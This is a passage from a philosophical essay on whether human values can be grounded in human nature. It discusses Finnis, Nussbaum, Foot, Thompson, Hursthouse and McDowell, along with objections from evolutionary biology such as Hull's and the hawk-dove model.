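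A human being who finds all company irritating is a harder case. Finnis holds that knowledge is good even for people who feel no curiosity, so he cannot say that friendship is no good to this man just because he has no inclination towards it. Yet Finnis's method starts from inclinations that people experience in themselves and is meant to show what is good for them and for others like them. This man is unlike them because he lacks the inclination. If friendship is good for him anyway, the reason must be that he is human, which looks like the appeal to nature that Finnis wanted to avoid. In practice Finnis would not judge him harshly, since people may reasonably give some goods little place in their lives.

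In 2001 the American philosopher Mark Murphy tried to combine the two approaches, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls "inclinationism" and "derivationism". Inclinationists hold that people grasp what is good by reflecting on what they already pursue, while derivationists hold that people work it out by studying human nature. Inclinationism explains how people who have never studied metaphysics know that friendship is good. Natural law theorists find it hard to reject derivationism completely, because if human nature explains why something is good, people should be able to work out from human nature that it is good.

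Each method could also help with the other's main problem. People might start with clear cases such as health, knowledge and friendship, and notice that each involves some human capacity working well. That would give them a bridging premise, which they could use to examine doubtful cases such as prestige and exclude some of them on principle. This approach is sensible, and it lets people use facts about human beings to correct what seems self-evident. But someone must still decide what counts as a capacity and what counts as its working well. Otherwise the premise could count domination as a good, since humans have a capacity for it and some exercise it very skilfully.

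### Nussbaum's change of justification

Martha Nussbaum began with a more openly Aristotelian view. In "Human Functioning and Social Justice" (1992), she defended what she called Aristotelian essentialism, the view that human life has central defining features. She argued against people who thought outsiders should never criticise a culture's traditions, including an anthropologist who regretted that vaccination in India had ended the cult of a smallpox goddess. Nussbaum listed features that people in many societies recognise as human, including mortality, bodily need, early dependence, practical reason and play. She then asked what people must be able to do to live well with those features.

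Even then, Nussbaum claimed to describe human nature only from within human experience. She looked at stories about gods and monsters to see which changes would make a creature no longer human. Immortal gods, for example, have little use for courage as humans know it.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum set out ten central capabilities. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, an idea she shares with the economist Amartya Sen. The ten are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She argues that governments should bring every citizen up to a threshold in each, and that a surplus in one does not make up for a shortage in another. Someone who fasts may eat as little as someone who is starving, but could have eaten. Nussbaum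 makes capabilities the goal because she wants to leave people free to make such choices.

By this time she had changed the justification so that citizens would not have to accept Aristotle's view of human beings. She turned to John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles for their own reasons. For example, a Catholic may value bodily integrity because God made the body, while an atheist may value it because assault causes suffering. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), Nussbaum wrote that human nature shows what people can do but not what they should value, a position close to Grisez's on Hume's gap.

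The political advantage is obvious, but basing the list on agreement makes it once again a set of values that people hold, and humanity as a whole has not endorsed it. Nussbaum claims only that a consensus could grow out of views that people have now, and a possible agreement commits nobody. If what matters is what reasonable people would accept, someone must decide who counts as reasonable. Nussbaum's answer requires respect for others as equals, so a convinced defender of caste has no veto. The list then depends on the principle of equal respect, which cannot get its authority from an agreement that excludes everyone who rejects equal respect.

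Nussbaum herself does not let actual agreement settle the matter, because she thinks people often adjust their wishes to what they can get. She describes Jayamma, a woman in Kerala who carried bricks at a kiln for decades, earned less than the men and had no chance of promotion, but did not protest because she took this to be how things were. In Nussbaum's view, such acceptance does not make an arrangement just. She therefore supports the list mainly by appealing to considered judgments about human dignity, and uses the consensus to explain how diverse citizens could live under it. This is a good reply to the charge that she is merely counting opinions, but she then needs to show why a dignified human life includes these ten capabilities, as her essentialism had tried to do.

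### Comparing the lists

| | Finnis (1980) | Murphy (2001) | Nussbaum (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and body | Life | Life | Life; bodily health; bodily integrity |
| Thought | Knowledge | Knowledge | Senses, imagination and thought |
| Beauty | Aesthetic experience | Aesthetic experience | Part of senses, imagination and thought |
| Other people | Sociability | Friendship and community | Affiliation |
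| Running one's life | Practical reasonableness | Excellence in agency | Practical reason |
| Play | Play | Excellence in work and play | Play |
| Religion | Religion | Religion | Protected as a freedom |
| Feelings | No separate entry | Inner peace; happiness | Emotions |
| Other species | No separate entry | No separate entry | Other species |
| Political and material power | No separate entry | No separate entry | Control over one's environment |

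The agreement about life, thought, company and running one's own life is encouraging, but these three philosophers did not reach it independently. All of them learned from Aristotle, and Finnis and Murphy also learned from Aquinas.

Play is on all three lists, though Aquinas did not mention it among his precepts. Murphy pairs it with work and requires excellence, which would seem to exclude someone who enjoys football but plays it badly. Finnis would include that person. Nussbaum requires only the opportunity to play, so a workaholic who could take Sundays off but doesn't still has what the state owes her.

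They disagree more deeply about religion. Finnis and Murphy think that religion itself makes a life better. Nussbaum protects religious practice without claiming that believers gain a good that others miss, because atheists could not join a consensus that included this claim. Finnis can reply that honest atheists share in the good as he defines it, but many believers would not recognise that good as religion.

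Nussbaum lists what governments owe their citizens, including control over one's environment, which covers political participation, property rights and the right to seek work on equal terms. Finnis lists what is worth choosing for its own sake, and he treats property as valuable only as a means to goods such as life. A forager who has never voted or owned land does not seem to be missing a basic human good, but a government that denies a citizen the vote because she is a woman does her a serious wrong.

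## Foot and Thompson: moral goodness as natural goodness, 1958–2008

Philippa Foot argued that ordinary descriptions of living things already contain standards, so nobody has to add an "ought" from outside. Finnis, by contrast, tried to identify human goods without deducing them from facts about human nature, and Nussbaum came to rely partly on what citizens could agree about. Foot was an atheist, and her theory has no place for Aquinas's lawgiver, although reading Aquinas convinced her that there are always grounds for calling a trait a virtue or a vice.

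Foot took about forty years to reach this position. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), she recalled returning to Oxford in 1945, when news of the concentration camps had just arrived. Leading moral philosophers then held that moral judgments express attitudes. Foot thought that if they were right, telling a Nazi "we are right, and you are wrong" would have no substance.

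In "Moral Beliefs" (1959), Foot argued that people cannot call just anything good. A man could not intelligibly be proud of laying one hand on the other three times in an hour unless, for example, he was recovering from a stroke. To make hand-clasping a moral duty, he would have to connect it with human good or harm, not simply praise those who did it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she also argued that everyone has reason to be virtuous. People need working limbs whatever they want to do, and she thought they need virtues such as justice in much the same way, because they depend on cooperation with others.

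This argument is hard to defend when an honest man faces ruin and one lie would save him. Foot first replied that people should assess the general disposition to be just, not each act separately, but she came to doubt this. In "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972), she compared morality with etiquette. The rules of etiquette apply even to people who don't care about manners, but they give those people no reason to obey. Foot concluded that someone who rejects morality may likewise be a villain without being irrational. She gave up the claim that everyone has reason to pursue what is morally good, but she still thought that facts about human life determine what that is.

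Foot restored that claim in *Natural Goodness* (2001). By then she had a general account of what makes something a defect in a living thing, based on the work of Michael Thompson, who had been her graduate student in Los Angeles.

### What counts as eating

Thompson studied what people must already assume when they describe something as alive. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, an organism eats only if it takes in something that normally nourishes its kind and absorbs it in a way that yields nutrition. If syrup seeps into a cut on a dog's paw and a little sugar reaches its blood, the dog gains some energy, but it has not eaten. A tapeworm, which has no mouth or gut, feeds by absorbing sugar through its skin. An observer therefore needs some idea of how that kind of animal lives to tell whether it is eating.

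Thompson (2007), in *Apprehending Human Form*, gives other examples. An amoeba reproduces when it divides, but a human being does not reproduce when one of their cells divides, although biology textbooks describe both divisions on the same pages. A sparrow that a predator caught in the nest had wings, even though it never flew. Each description depends on something beyond the individual, which Thompson calls its life form, meaning the way its kind characteristically lives.

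Thompson concludes that people don't get the idea of a life form by generalising from neutral facts about individual organisms, because they already rely on that idea when they identify something as a wing or a meal. This seems right about the idea of a life form in general, but it doesn't settle how anyone knows what a particular life form is like. Thompson agrees that for jellyfish, the only way to find out is to observe them.

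### A jellyfish with 144 tentacles

He imagines an expert diver who finds a strange jellyfish on a distant reef. It has unusually short tentacles and a thin bell that spreads over the rest of it like an umbrella. The diver first takes it for a cross jelly, a familiar species, that has been deformed, perhaps by pollution. But that reef and another many miles away turn out to be full of similar jellyfish, so the diver decides that they are a new species and names it the umbrella jelly. The first specimen now looks healthy apart from a few broken tentacles, because the diver is comparing it with a different life form.

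The monograph includes the sentence "The umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles". This does not mean that every umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles, since some have lost a few, or that 144 is the average. It could be true even if hardly any adult had the full number. Thompson took the point from Elizabeth Anscombe, Foot's friend and colleague at Oxford, who observed in "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958) that humans have a certain number of teeth although the average human does not. Foot gives the number as 32, and very few people have them all.

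Thompson's better example is the egg of the umbrella jelly, which the monograph describes as growing into a polyp and then into an adult that lays hundreds of eggs. Because the population is roughly stable, nearly all of those eggs must die before they grow up. The monograph's description is correct even though almost no egg develops that way.

Foot calls such statements, including "Wolves hunt in packs", Aristotelian categoricals. They describe how a kind of creature lives, and each helps explain others. The tentacles catch food, the food supports growth, and growth makes reproduction possible. Together, these statements help an observer decide which specimens are typical. Foot told Voorhoeve that people usually lose teeth through blows or decay, so she regarded a gap as an imperfection rather than a second normal pattern. She admitted that teeth were a poor example, since people can chew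 perfectly well with fewer than 32.

Thompson compares a life form to a language. A linguist who writes that a French word means "snow" is describing a standard that speakers can fail to meet, not reporting how often they use the word correctly. The comparison makes this kind of generality easier to grasp, but it is awkward for anyone who wants standards that don't depend on people's attitudes. French would not exist without French speakers, and if enough of them came to use the word for rain, it would mean rain. Thompson distinguishes a language from the community that speaks it, as he distinguishes a life form from the population that has it. Even so, speakers can change what a word means by changing their conventions, and oaks can't make shallow roots good that way.

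### From description to defect

Aristotelian categoricals support a distinctive kind of inference:

1. The S does F.
2. This individual is an S and does not do F.
3. So this individual is defective in that respect.

Lott (2018), in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, gives the example of Annie, an Asian elephant with three legs. Annie is defective in this respect because the Asian elephant has four legs. That statement doesn't imply that Annie has four legs, or even that any living elephant does, since a horrible disease might have attacked them all. So Annie doesn't refute it in the way that a black swan refutes "all swans are white".

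Hume objected that no "ought" follows from premises that contain only an "is". Foot answers that premise 1 looks like a plain description but already sets a standard. This moves the evaluation into a premise, as a follower of Hume may complain, but everyone accepts premises of this kind about plants and animals, and it is hard to see whose attitude they could express. Land, in *Natural Goodness in Philippa Foot (1920–2010)*, explains how Foot used this point against philosophers who thought that calling something good always means approving or recommending it. They would have to interpret "those are good roots" as advice about which roots to choose if one were a tree.

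The inference needs a restriction, because not every true statement about how a species looks supports a judgment of defect. The blue tit, a small European bird, has a blue patch on its head. As far as Foot knew, the patch does nothing for the bird, so a blue tit without one would be rare but not defective. The peacock's bright tail is different because it attracts a mate. As Levy (2009) explains, Foot thought Thompson had not isolated the right kind of statement, and she required the feature to play a part in the life of the species, which for plants and animals means a part in development, self-maintenance or reproduction. Foot and Thompson may differ only slightly, since Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism*, points out that Thompson also expects these statements to connect with one another through purposes.

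Foot distinguishes playing a part in this sense from being an adaptation. In a passage quoted by Hendley (2009) in *Reassuring Ourselves of the Reality of Ethical Reasons*, she explains that calling a feature an adaptation is a claim about the species' past. A feature's function, by contrast, is the part it plays in how individuals live at a given time. It is disputed whether biology allows function to be separated from adaptation in this way.

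Under this restriction, a feature is not a defect merely because it is unusual. "Species-typical" here describes a standard, so neither counting blue tits nor explaining how they evolved can settle whether a bare-headed one has anything wrong with it. The difficulty is now to say what a species' life consists in, though for a blue tit this can be done fairly briefly.

### Roots, wolves and promises

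On Foot's view, an oak with shallow roots is defective even if it stands in a sheltered valley where no gale ever reaches it.

Foot then considers a wolf that eats its share of the kill but does not join the hunt. She judges this wolf defective because wolves live by hunting in packs. The defect is in what the animal does, whereas the oak's was in one of its parts. The wolf may benefit from its defect, since it eats as much as the others and is less likely to be kicked by an elk. The standard therefore can't be the individual's own advantage. Foot makes the same point about bees, whose stinging protects the colony more than it benefits the bee that stings. In 1959 she had tried to show that justice benefits the just person, but she could not show this for someone in a tight corner. If a wolf can be defective while benefiting from its defect, she no longer needs to show that justice benefits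 the just person.

Her main human example is the practice of promising, and she takes her explanation of it from Anscombe. People often need to rely on what someone else will do later, when that person may be out of sight or in a different mood. Suppose a widow can sow her small farm alone but can't harvest it alone. In April a neighbour promises to help in September. She can't force him, and he may not be especially fond of her. It makes sense for her to sow only if his promise gives him a reason to turn up even when he would rather go fishing. Promises let people bind one another's wills in this way, and much of human life depends on them.

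Anscombe called something an Aristotelian necessity if the good of a kind of creature depends on it. Clewell (2011), in *The Promise and Limits of Natural Normativity in a Neo-Aristotelian Virtue Ethics*, explains the idea with bees, which need to belong to a colony. Foot thinks humans need promises in this sense, and that someone who gives a promise no weight once it becomes inconvenient has a defect, as the idle wolf does. But she thinks it may be reasonable to break a trivial promise for an unexpected chance to fulfil a long-cherished wish.

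Foot argues for rights in the same way. The Philosophers' Magazine quotes her as saying that human life depends on being able to sleep without a passing stranger thinking it all right to kill us or take the tools we need for tomorrow's work. By contrast, she told Voorhoeve, nobody could seriously claim a right not to be annoyed, because not being annoyed isn't that important in human life. These examples give the human-nature reading some definite content, and the argument is based on what people need, regardless of what they think.

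Foot's argument has a gap, though. Humans need a practice of promising, but the practice survives even though some people break their word, so humans seem to need only that most people keep most of their promises. Foot needs the stronger premise that the sound human will is one that treats promises as binding. Someone might propose "humans keep their promises when it suits them" as a more accurate account of the species, and that sentence would be a good Aristotelian categorical if it were true.

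### What reason changes

According to Foot, an animal goes for the good thing it sees, whereas "human beings go for what they see as good". If a deer had a taste for alcohol and a steady supply, it would probably drink itself to death. A man can know what drink is doing to him and may stop, so humans need the virtue of temperance and are capable of it. Foot asked Voorhoeve why humans' need for temperance should call for a different kind of evaluation from deer's need for speed.

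Foot accepts that reason changes what people evaluate. When people judge that someone is cruel or dishonest, they judge how well he recognises reasons and acts on them, which she calls the goodness of his will. A vice is a defect of will. It differs from lameness because people are usually responsible for their vices. Foot disliked calling all these judgments "moral", because the word suggests concern for others, and someone who neglects his own health also has a defect of will.

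Reason also changes how reproduction bears on human good. A healthy plant that never produced seeds would have failed at one of the main activities of its life. Foot regards infertility as a defect in a human being too, which many people will dispute. But she denies that this makes the choice to be childless, or even celibate, defective, because "human good is not the same as plant or animal good". People may have good reasons to live without children, and virtue may even require it. On this view the contented nun's choice is no sign that anything is wrong with her, so the theory handles unusual choices better than a crude appeal to biology would.

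Because people may rationally give up survival or reproduction, these no longer determine the human good, and Foot needs another standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recognises that "whatever people have good reason to do" is too empty to help, and answers on her behalf that human needs constrain what counts as reasoning well. Foot had listed some of these needs in a 1977 essay on euthanasia: not having to work far beyond one's capacity, the support of a family or community, more or less enough to eat, hopes for the future, and rest at night. She later said that thinking about deprivation was the best way into the subject. Her list describes a wretched life fairly precisely but gives much less help in choosing between two decent ones, so the nineteen-year-old with the sick father would still have to weigh knowledge against family.

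### Is it good for you to be a good human?

Foot's theory, like Aristotle's function argument, leaves a gap between being good of one's kind and having a life that is good for oneself. In her own example, the swiftest deer runs ahead of the herd and is the first to fall into the hunter's trap.

Lott thinks it is a mistake to conclude from this case that excellence and benefit merely tend to go together. He distinguishes having a capacity from exercising it freely. Speed itself is never bad for a deer. The trap harms the deer by stopping it from running, feeding and doing the other things that make up a deer's life. Likewise, the meat a zookeeper gives a wolf benefits it because meat suits a wolf's digestion. Lott adds that the wolf is worse off for being unable to hunt, even though hunting is dangerous. On his account, what is good for a creature is whatever supports or makes up the life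 characteristic of its kind.

This works well for food and injury, since what counts as either depends on the kind of animal. It works less well for bull elk, which fight over mates each autumn and sometimes die from it. Lott maintains that the fighting is good for an elk and only the injuries are bad. But a bull that avoids every fight, feeds well and dies of old age has not obviously lived badly from his own point of view, even if he is a poor specimen.

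Foot considers a much nastier version of this problem, the case of Frederick and Rosemary West, who abused and murdered children and enjoyed it. She says that someone who had helped them continue would surely not have benefited them, and concludes that happiness, in the sense in which it is the human good, excludes pleasure in evil. Most people will share her reaction, but perhaps only because they are appalled, and not because they have seen that cruelty was bad for the Wests themselves. The human-nature reading concerns what is good *for* humans, so it needs the connection that Lott and Foot defend, and their argument is weakest where a person prospers by harming others.

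### Hursthouse's four ends

Foot said little about what a good human life includes beyond basic needs. Rosalind Hursthouse, a philosopher from New Zealand and a former student of Foot's, was more specific in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). Hendley sets out the four ends by which, in her view, people judge whether a social animal is living well:

1. its own survival;
2. the continuance of its species;
3. its characteristic freedom from pain and its characteristic enjoyments;
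4. the good functioning of its social group.

Plants have only the first two ends. Animals that can feel also have the third, and social animals have all four. Roughly, a group functions well when it helps its members achieve the other three ends in their characteristic way. The idle wolf may achieve those three, but it fails the fourth because it doesn't help the pack. Hursthouse judges human character traits by the same four ends because she regards humans as "part of the natural, biological order of living things" (quoted in Moosavi). Honesty, for example, lets people cooperate and learn from one another, and without courage they could not defend their children.

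Hursthouse thinks humans differ from other animals in an important way, however. Wolves have a characteristic way of getting food, but humans have foraged, farmed, fished and worked for wages, and none of these is *the* human way. In her view, humans characteristically act in ways they can rightly see as good, or as something they have reason to do. A man therefore can't defend cheating by pointing out that most people cheat, because being common doesn't make a practice characteristic in this sense. Nor can he object to a reform just because humans have never lived that way.

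The test needs the word "rightly", because otherwise any practice that people sincerely approved of would qualify, including slavery. But this means that someone must already be able to tell good reasons from bad ones before using the test. The four ends still limit the answer, since it would be hard to defend a supposed virtue that shortened lives, caused pain and set neighbours against one another. However, Hursthouse gives the ends no weights, and they often conflict, as when a soldier risks his own survival to protect his group, so they support at most a partial ordering of character traits.

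### McDowell's wolf

Even if Foot and Hursthouse are right about which humans are good ones, a person might still ask why he should care. A gardener may agree that some aphids are good aphids and still wish that they were all defective. In *Foot without Achilles' Heel*, Hlobil and Nieswandt quote the version of this question that David Copp and David Sobel put to Foot in 2004: "why I should especially care about being a good human".

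John McDowell, a philosopher at Pittsburgh, had raised a similar difficulty in "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995). He wrote the paper before *Natural Goodness* appeared, but directed it at views Foot already held. He imagines a wolf that acquires reason. Until then it joined the hunt, as wolves do. Now it can consider alternatives, and it notices that it could idle while the others hunt and still take its share of the meat, so it asks why it should help. Someone tells the wolf that wolves need to cooperate to hunt well. The wolf can accept this and still ask what the needs of wolves have to do with its own choice.

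The logic of Aristotelian categoricals supports the wolf. "The Asian elephant has four legs" does not imply that Annie has four, and "wolves need to cooperate" likewise does not imply that this wolf needs to. Because such statements can be true despite exceptions, no one can apply them directly to an individual. McDowell concludes that once an animal can reason, "the nature of the species abdicates from a previously unquestionable authority" over what it does.

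McDowell does not think that the wolf must therefore be selfish. It might find good reasons to cooperate, but only by thinking about what is worth doing. He believes that upbringing gives people a "second nature", a trained ability to see such reasons, and that they can examine their moral outlook only piece by piece while relying on the rest of it. He borrows Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea. Hendley worries that this account does too little to distinguish ethics from a game that people could have played differently. Foot's facts about what humans need would help here, because they show that a community without promises would lose much more than a game. McDowell could accept those facts, as long as they inform a person's thinking and don't replace it.

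### Is reason itself relative to the species?

Foot's own answer began with a question from her friend Warren Quinn, who asked why anyone should care so much about practical rationality if a despicable act could be rational. Philosophers had usually started with a theory of rationality, such as that a rational person satisfies as many of his desires as possible, and then tried to show that acting morally is rational by that theory. Foot decided that this order was wrong, and that a theory of rationality must fit what people already know about acting well and badly.

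Foot pressed Voorhoeve with the case of a young smoker who says he doesn't care about getting lung cancer in twenty years. Most people would call him silly. If they are right, rationality requires more than pursuing what one cares about now. But then, Foot argued, it is very hard to find a reason to include prudence that isn't also a reason to include justice and charity. Voorhoeve had suggested that a person's future projects will still be his own, unlike other people's projects. Foot replied that humans need both prudence and justice, and that lacking either is a defect in practical reason. This is consistent with her theory, but it will not persuade someone who doubts that human needs set the standard.

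In her last essay, "Rationality and Goodness" (2004), Foot discusses a farm boy from the Sudetenland, a German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. He and a companion were sentenced to death for refusing to join the SS. He wrote to his family that he and his companion would rather die than stain their consciences. Foot thinks his choice was plainly rational, and that any theory that makes this doubtful must be wrong. She does not claim that dying was in his interest, and she allows that he may have wanted very much to live.

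On Foot's view, acting morally is rational by the standard of *human* practical reason. Good eyesight in an owl is different from good eyesight in a mole, and good reasoning about what to do may differ between rational species in the same way. A human being who reasons well gives weight to what humans need from one another. This is also a reply to McDowell's example of a rational wolf. A wolf that became rational would have a wolf's practical reason, not a neutral kind that let it stand outside its own life form, and its reasoning might be defective if it took no account of the pack.

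Thompson grants that justice might have no place in the life of intelligent Martians, and that a just Martian might even be a twisted one. He also concedes that an immoralist could accept the whole theory of life forms. Callicles, a character in one of Plato's dialogues, thinks that an upbringing in justice cripples strong natures. In Thompson's description, Callicles sees the just man as a human bonsai. Callicles and Foot agree that humans have a natural standard but disagree about what it is, and the logic of life forms can't settle their dispute. Foot starts from the conviction that the farm boy chose well, rather than deriving his rationality from that logic.

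In *Natural, Artifactual, and Moral Goodness*, Crane and Sandler (2017) agree with Foot that people judge things as members of kinds, whether cacti, toasters or human beings. But they argue that moral standards have a different source from standards for healthy plants, and that they apply to kinds that are not biological, since there could be moral agents who are not human. On this view, being a Martian would not exempt someone from criticism for breaking promises, though facts about humans would still help determine which character traits are virtues in humans. This is easier to believe than Thompson's view of the Martians, but accepting it means giving up the claim that moral goodness is a kind of natural goodness.

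### Does Foot need a duty to be a good human?

Hlobil and Nieswandt argue that Copp and Sobel's question rests on a misreading. Critics take Foot's argument to include the premise "we ought to be good human beings" and ask her to justify it, but she never asserts it and, on Hlobil and Nieswandt's interpretation, does not need it. The premise would need support if she used it, since someone can sensibly say that all these land mines are defective and that they should be defective.

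They distinguish a reason for doing something from an explanation of why it is a reason. If a friend helped you get a job, that is reason enough to thank her. On Foot's theory, it is a reason because a human being who didn't see it as one would be reasoning defectively. You can have good reason to thank her without knowing this or caring about being a good specimen, just as people can draw a valid conclusion without being able to prove that their rule of inference is valid. Foot says in *Natural Goodness* that the question is whether people have reason to aim at what a good human being aims at, such as keeping faith with others, not whether they have reason to aim at being good human beings.

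Foot thinks that nothing more can be said to someone who admits that he has a conclusive reason to keep his promise and still asks why he should. He may remain unmoved, but that is no objection to her theory, because people sometimes knowingly act irrationally.

This deals with the demand for a motive. The rational wolf was wrong to expect "wolves hunt in packs" to be his reason for hunting. "The others are counting on you" would be a much better one. But this does not show that the others' reliance is a reason for him. That would require a wolf's practical reason to be defective if it ignores the pack, and Callicles would say it is defective if it takes the pack into account. Hlobil and Nieswandt reply that a theorist may use any truths about human life, including those learned by observation, to explain what makes something a reason. This is a fair reply, but the explanation is only as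 good as the account of human life it relies on.

People therefore need a way to find out what a sound human will is like. Thompson argues that they don't have to study themselves as the diver studied the jellyfish. You know that you are hungry without observing yourself, and nobody could be hungry unless hunger had a place in the life of their kind, so you know at least one fact about human life without observation. He suggests that moral knowledge might be similar. But Callicles, who rejects conventional justice, also knows when he is hungry, so the example does little to show how people could know what a sound will is like.

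Thompson admits that people can judge which ways of thinking are sound in a human being only by using their own basic practical judgments, which come from upbringing and reflection. Hlobil and Nieswandt agree that nobody can pick out flourishing humans to study without already knowing a lot about what counts as a good reason. They think people first acquire this knowledge through moral education, and empirical research can extend it only afterwards. If this is right, the standard for human lives does not depend on whether anyone holds it as a value, but people brought up with different values may describe it differently and have no neutral way to check their descriptions.

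## Objections from biology and the replies, 1986–2024

Some philosophers of biology think that evolution leaves no room for human nature. David Hull made the best-known case for this in "On Human Nature" (1986). This view casts doubt on using biology as a neutral way to check a description of human life, even though zoologists with very different upbringings can agree about what a kidney does.

Hull rejected the idea that all humans, and only humans, share a set of traits that makes them human. Gold has a nature of this sort, because all gold atoms have 79 protons and no other atoms do. Hull argued that evolution produces nothing comparable in a species. People have different blood groups, for example, and none of these is the real human blood group from which the others deviate. Most of the traits that all humans share are also found in other animals. Language is more distinctive, but some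 people never acquire one.

If a trait were both universal among humans and unique to them, this would be temporary. A mutation could remove it from some babies, who would still be human, or another species could evolve it. For Hull, a species is a lineage, like a branch of a family tree, and individuals belong to it by descent rather than resemblance. A creature from another planet that looked exactly like a human would not be human. Philip Kitcher later argued similarly against Aristotelians that humans could gradually lose most of their ability to reason without becoming a new species, so rationality can't be what makes them human.

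Foot can accept most of these objections. "Humans keep promises" allows for exceptions and doesn't imply that only humans keep promises. She also tied a trait's function to the life of a species at a given time, so her view allows life forms to change. Hull's point about variation threatens her view more, because if no blood group is the real human one, the same may be true of ways of treating strangers.

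### Human nature without standards

Edouard Machery agreed with Hull that no set of traits defines human beings. In "A Plea for Human Nature" (2008), he proposed a less demanding notion of human nature as the traits that humans tend to have because of their species' evolution. Walking on two legs is part of human nature in this sense, although some people can't walk and birds also walk on two legs. Nearly everyone believes that water is wet, but that belief isn't part of human nature because people learn it from experience.

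Machery's notion of human nature combines two meanings of the term, what is common among humans and what evolution explains. The human-nature reading has to distinguish both from human nature as a standard. Psychologists and anthropologists can study human nature in Machery's sense, and Hull's argument doesn't undermine it, but it provides no guidance on how to live. Suppose men tend towards violent jealousy because jealous ancestors left more children. Jealousy would then be part of human nature, and a man without it would be unusual, but he would have no reason to regret lacking it.

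Foot instead asks what part a trait plays in the life of a species. The next objection is that even this question may have more than one answer.

### Hawks and doves

Foot judged that a wolf that eats without joining the hunt is defective, because wolves hunt in packs. Alasdair MacIntyre, Chrisoula Andreou and Joseph Millum questioned this kind of judgment in the 2000s. Suppose that every wolf pack has always included a few such free-riders, and that they raise as many pups as the hunters do. A careful naturalist might then write "Most wolves hunt, and a few live off the rest". By that description, nothing is wrong with the idle wolf. Its idleness even plays a part in its life, since the wolf saves energy and avoids being kicked by prey.

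A simple model shows how a mixture of this kind can last. John Maynard Smith and George Price developed it in the 1970s to explain why animals so often settle disputes without serious fighting. Two animals compete for a prize worth 2 units, which one can think of as extra offspring. A "hawk" fights until it wins or gets hurt, and it loses 4 units if injured. A "dove" puts on a display but retreats if the other animal attacks.

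| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk's average payoff | −1 | 2 |
| Dove's average payoff | 0 | 1 |

When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize, worth 2, or losing 4, for an average of −1. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk takes the prize and the dove gets nothing but is unhurt. When two doves meet, each gets the prize half the time, for an average of 1.

Let *p* be the share of hawks in the population. If animals meet at random, a hawk scores −*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average, or 2 − 3*p*, and a dove scores 1 − *p*. Both score 0.5 when *p* is one half, which is also the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury, 2/4. If the share of hawks rose to 60 per cent, hawks would score 0.2 and doves 0.4, so doves would leave more offspring and the share of hawks would fall. At 40 per cent, hawks would score 0.8 and doves 0.6, so the share of hawks would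 rise.

Suppose half of all humans bullied, half yielded, and both groups had equally many offspring. We couldn't then identify either habit as *the* human way by how common it was or how many offspring it produced. Comparing their functions wouldn't help either, since bullying wins prizes and yielding prevents injuries. The most accurate description would be "humans bully or yield", which implies no defect in either sort of person. It would therefore give Foot no grounds for saying that the bully has a defect of will.

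She could point out that in a population of only doves, everyone would get 1 instead of 0.5. Hursthouse's fourth end, the good functioning of the social group, seems to favour the doves for this reason. But a single hawk among them would get 2, so hawks would soon spread, and this imaginary species does not live without hawks. Someone who prefers the all-dove population is criticising the species' way of life rather than using it to judge an individual.

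The model is very simple, and nobody has shown that human cruelty or honesty follows it. It leaves out that people learn, punish bullies and choose whom to deal with. But it does show that a species can have two stable and incompatible ways of living, so knowing how its members live may not be enough to tell which of them live well.

Foot has a better reply, which is that the payoffs measure reproductive success rather than human good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasises that she never thought human good consists in survival and reproduction, and classes Andreou among the readers who wrongly attribute this view to her. Hawks and doves may have equally many offspring without living equally well. This correction is fair, but Foot then has to explain where her different measure of human good comes from.

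### Woodcock's dilemma and Jordan's reply

In 2006 Scott Woodcock argued that Foot faces a dilemma. If she takes her norms from how humans typically live, she has to endorse some morally ugly behaviour. If she excludes that behaviour by appealing to a moral standard, the standard does not come from nature.

Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*, reports one of Woodcock's examples, from research on cooperation. Free-riders tend to invade groups of altruists, and Woodcock claimed that the most effective ways of keeping them out involve prejudice against outsiders. If he is right, prejudice helps people cooperate with those around them, somewhat as promising does in Foot's theory. Yet Foot would call promise-keeping a virtue and prejudice a vice. She could explain that prejudice is unjust, but her theory was supposed to explain justice in terms of what humans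 need.

Julia Annas had raised a similar worry about Hursthouse, and *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the analogy between moral judgments...* (Allodi, 2019) spells it out as an argument. Reproduction is part of the human life cycle, and it burdens women more than men. If nature sets the standard, it seems to follow that women should let reproduction narrow their lives, and that a woman who refuses is defective. Hursthouse and Foot would both reject this conclusion, and Foot said outright that choosing not to have children is not defective. Annas thinks they are right to reject it but that their theory doesn't entitle them to. In her view, biological facts are only the material that reason works with. People need food and company whatever they decide, but they use reason to decide what to make of these needs.

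Jessy Jordan agrees with Woodcock that Foot's theory contains a standard that does not come from what is typical of humans, but he denies that this is a weakness. He argues that it would be one only if Foot were trying to justify a particular conception of human goodness, and that she is not. This reading fits her discussion of the farm boy who refused to join the SS, where she took it for granted that he had chosen well.

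Jordan's reply is convincing as an interpretation of Foot. It is much less helpful to anyone who hopes to learn humanity's values from human nature, because that person wants support for a particular conception of human goodness, and Jordan defends Foot by arguing that she never meant to provide that support.

### Millgram's Pollyanna problem

Elijah Millgram complained in 2009 that neo-Aristotelians assume a flattering picture of human beings. Foot's examples of human life, for instance, are promises, friendships and neighbours who can sleep safely. Moosavi calls this objection the Pollyanna problem, after the optimistic heroine of a children's novel. Millgram cited research suggesting that people care too much about high rank for any kind of justice to be possible, and that natural selection has adapted men to commit rape in some circumstances. Andreou pointed out that sociobiologists find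 functions for maternal love and also for mothers' killing of infants of one sex.

Some of this research is poor. Elisabeth Lloyd and Kitcher, among others, strongly criticised the work on rape. But Moosavi thinks Foot's defenders shouldn't rely on such criticism, because even excellent research would be very unlikely to arrive at exactly the virtues people already accept. This seems right. Millgram's point also needs only the desire for rank, which is much less controversial than an adaptation for rape.

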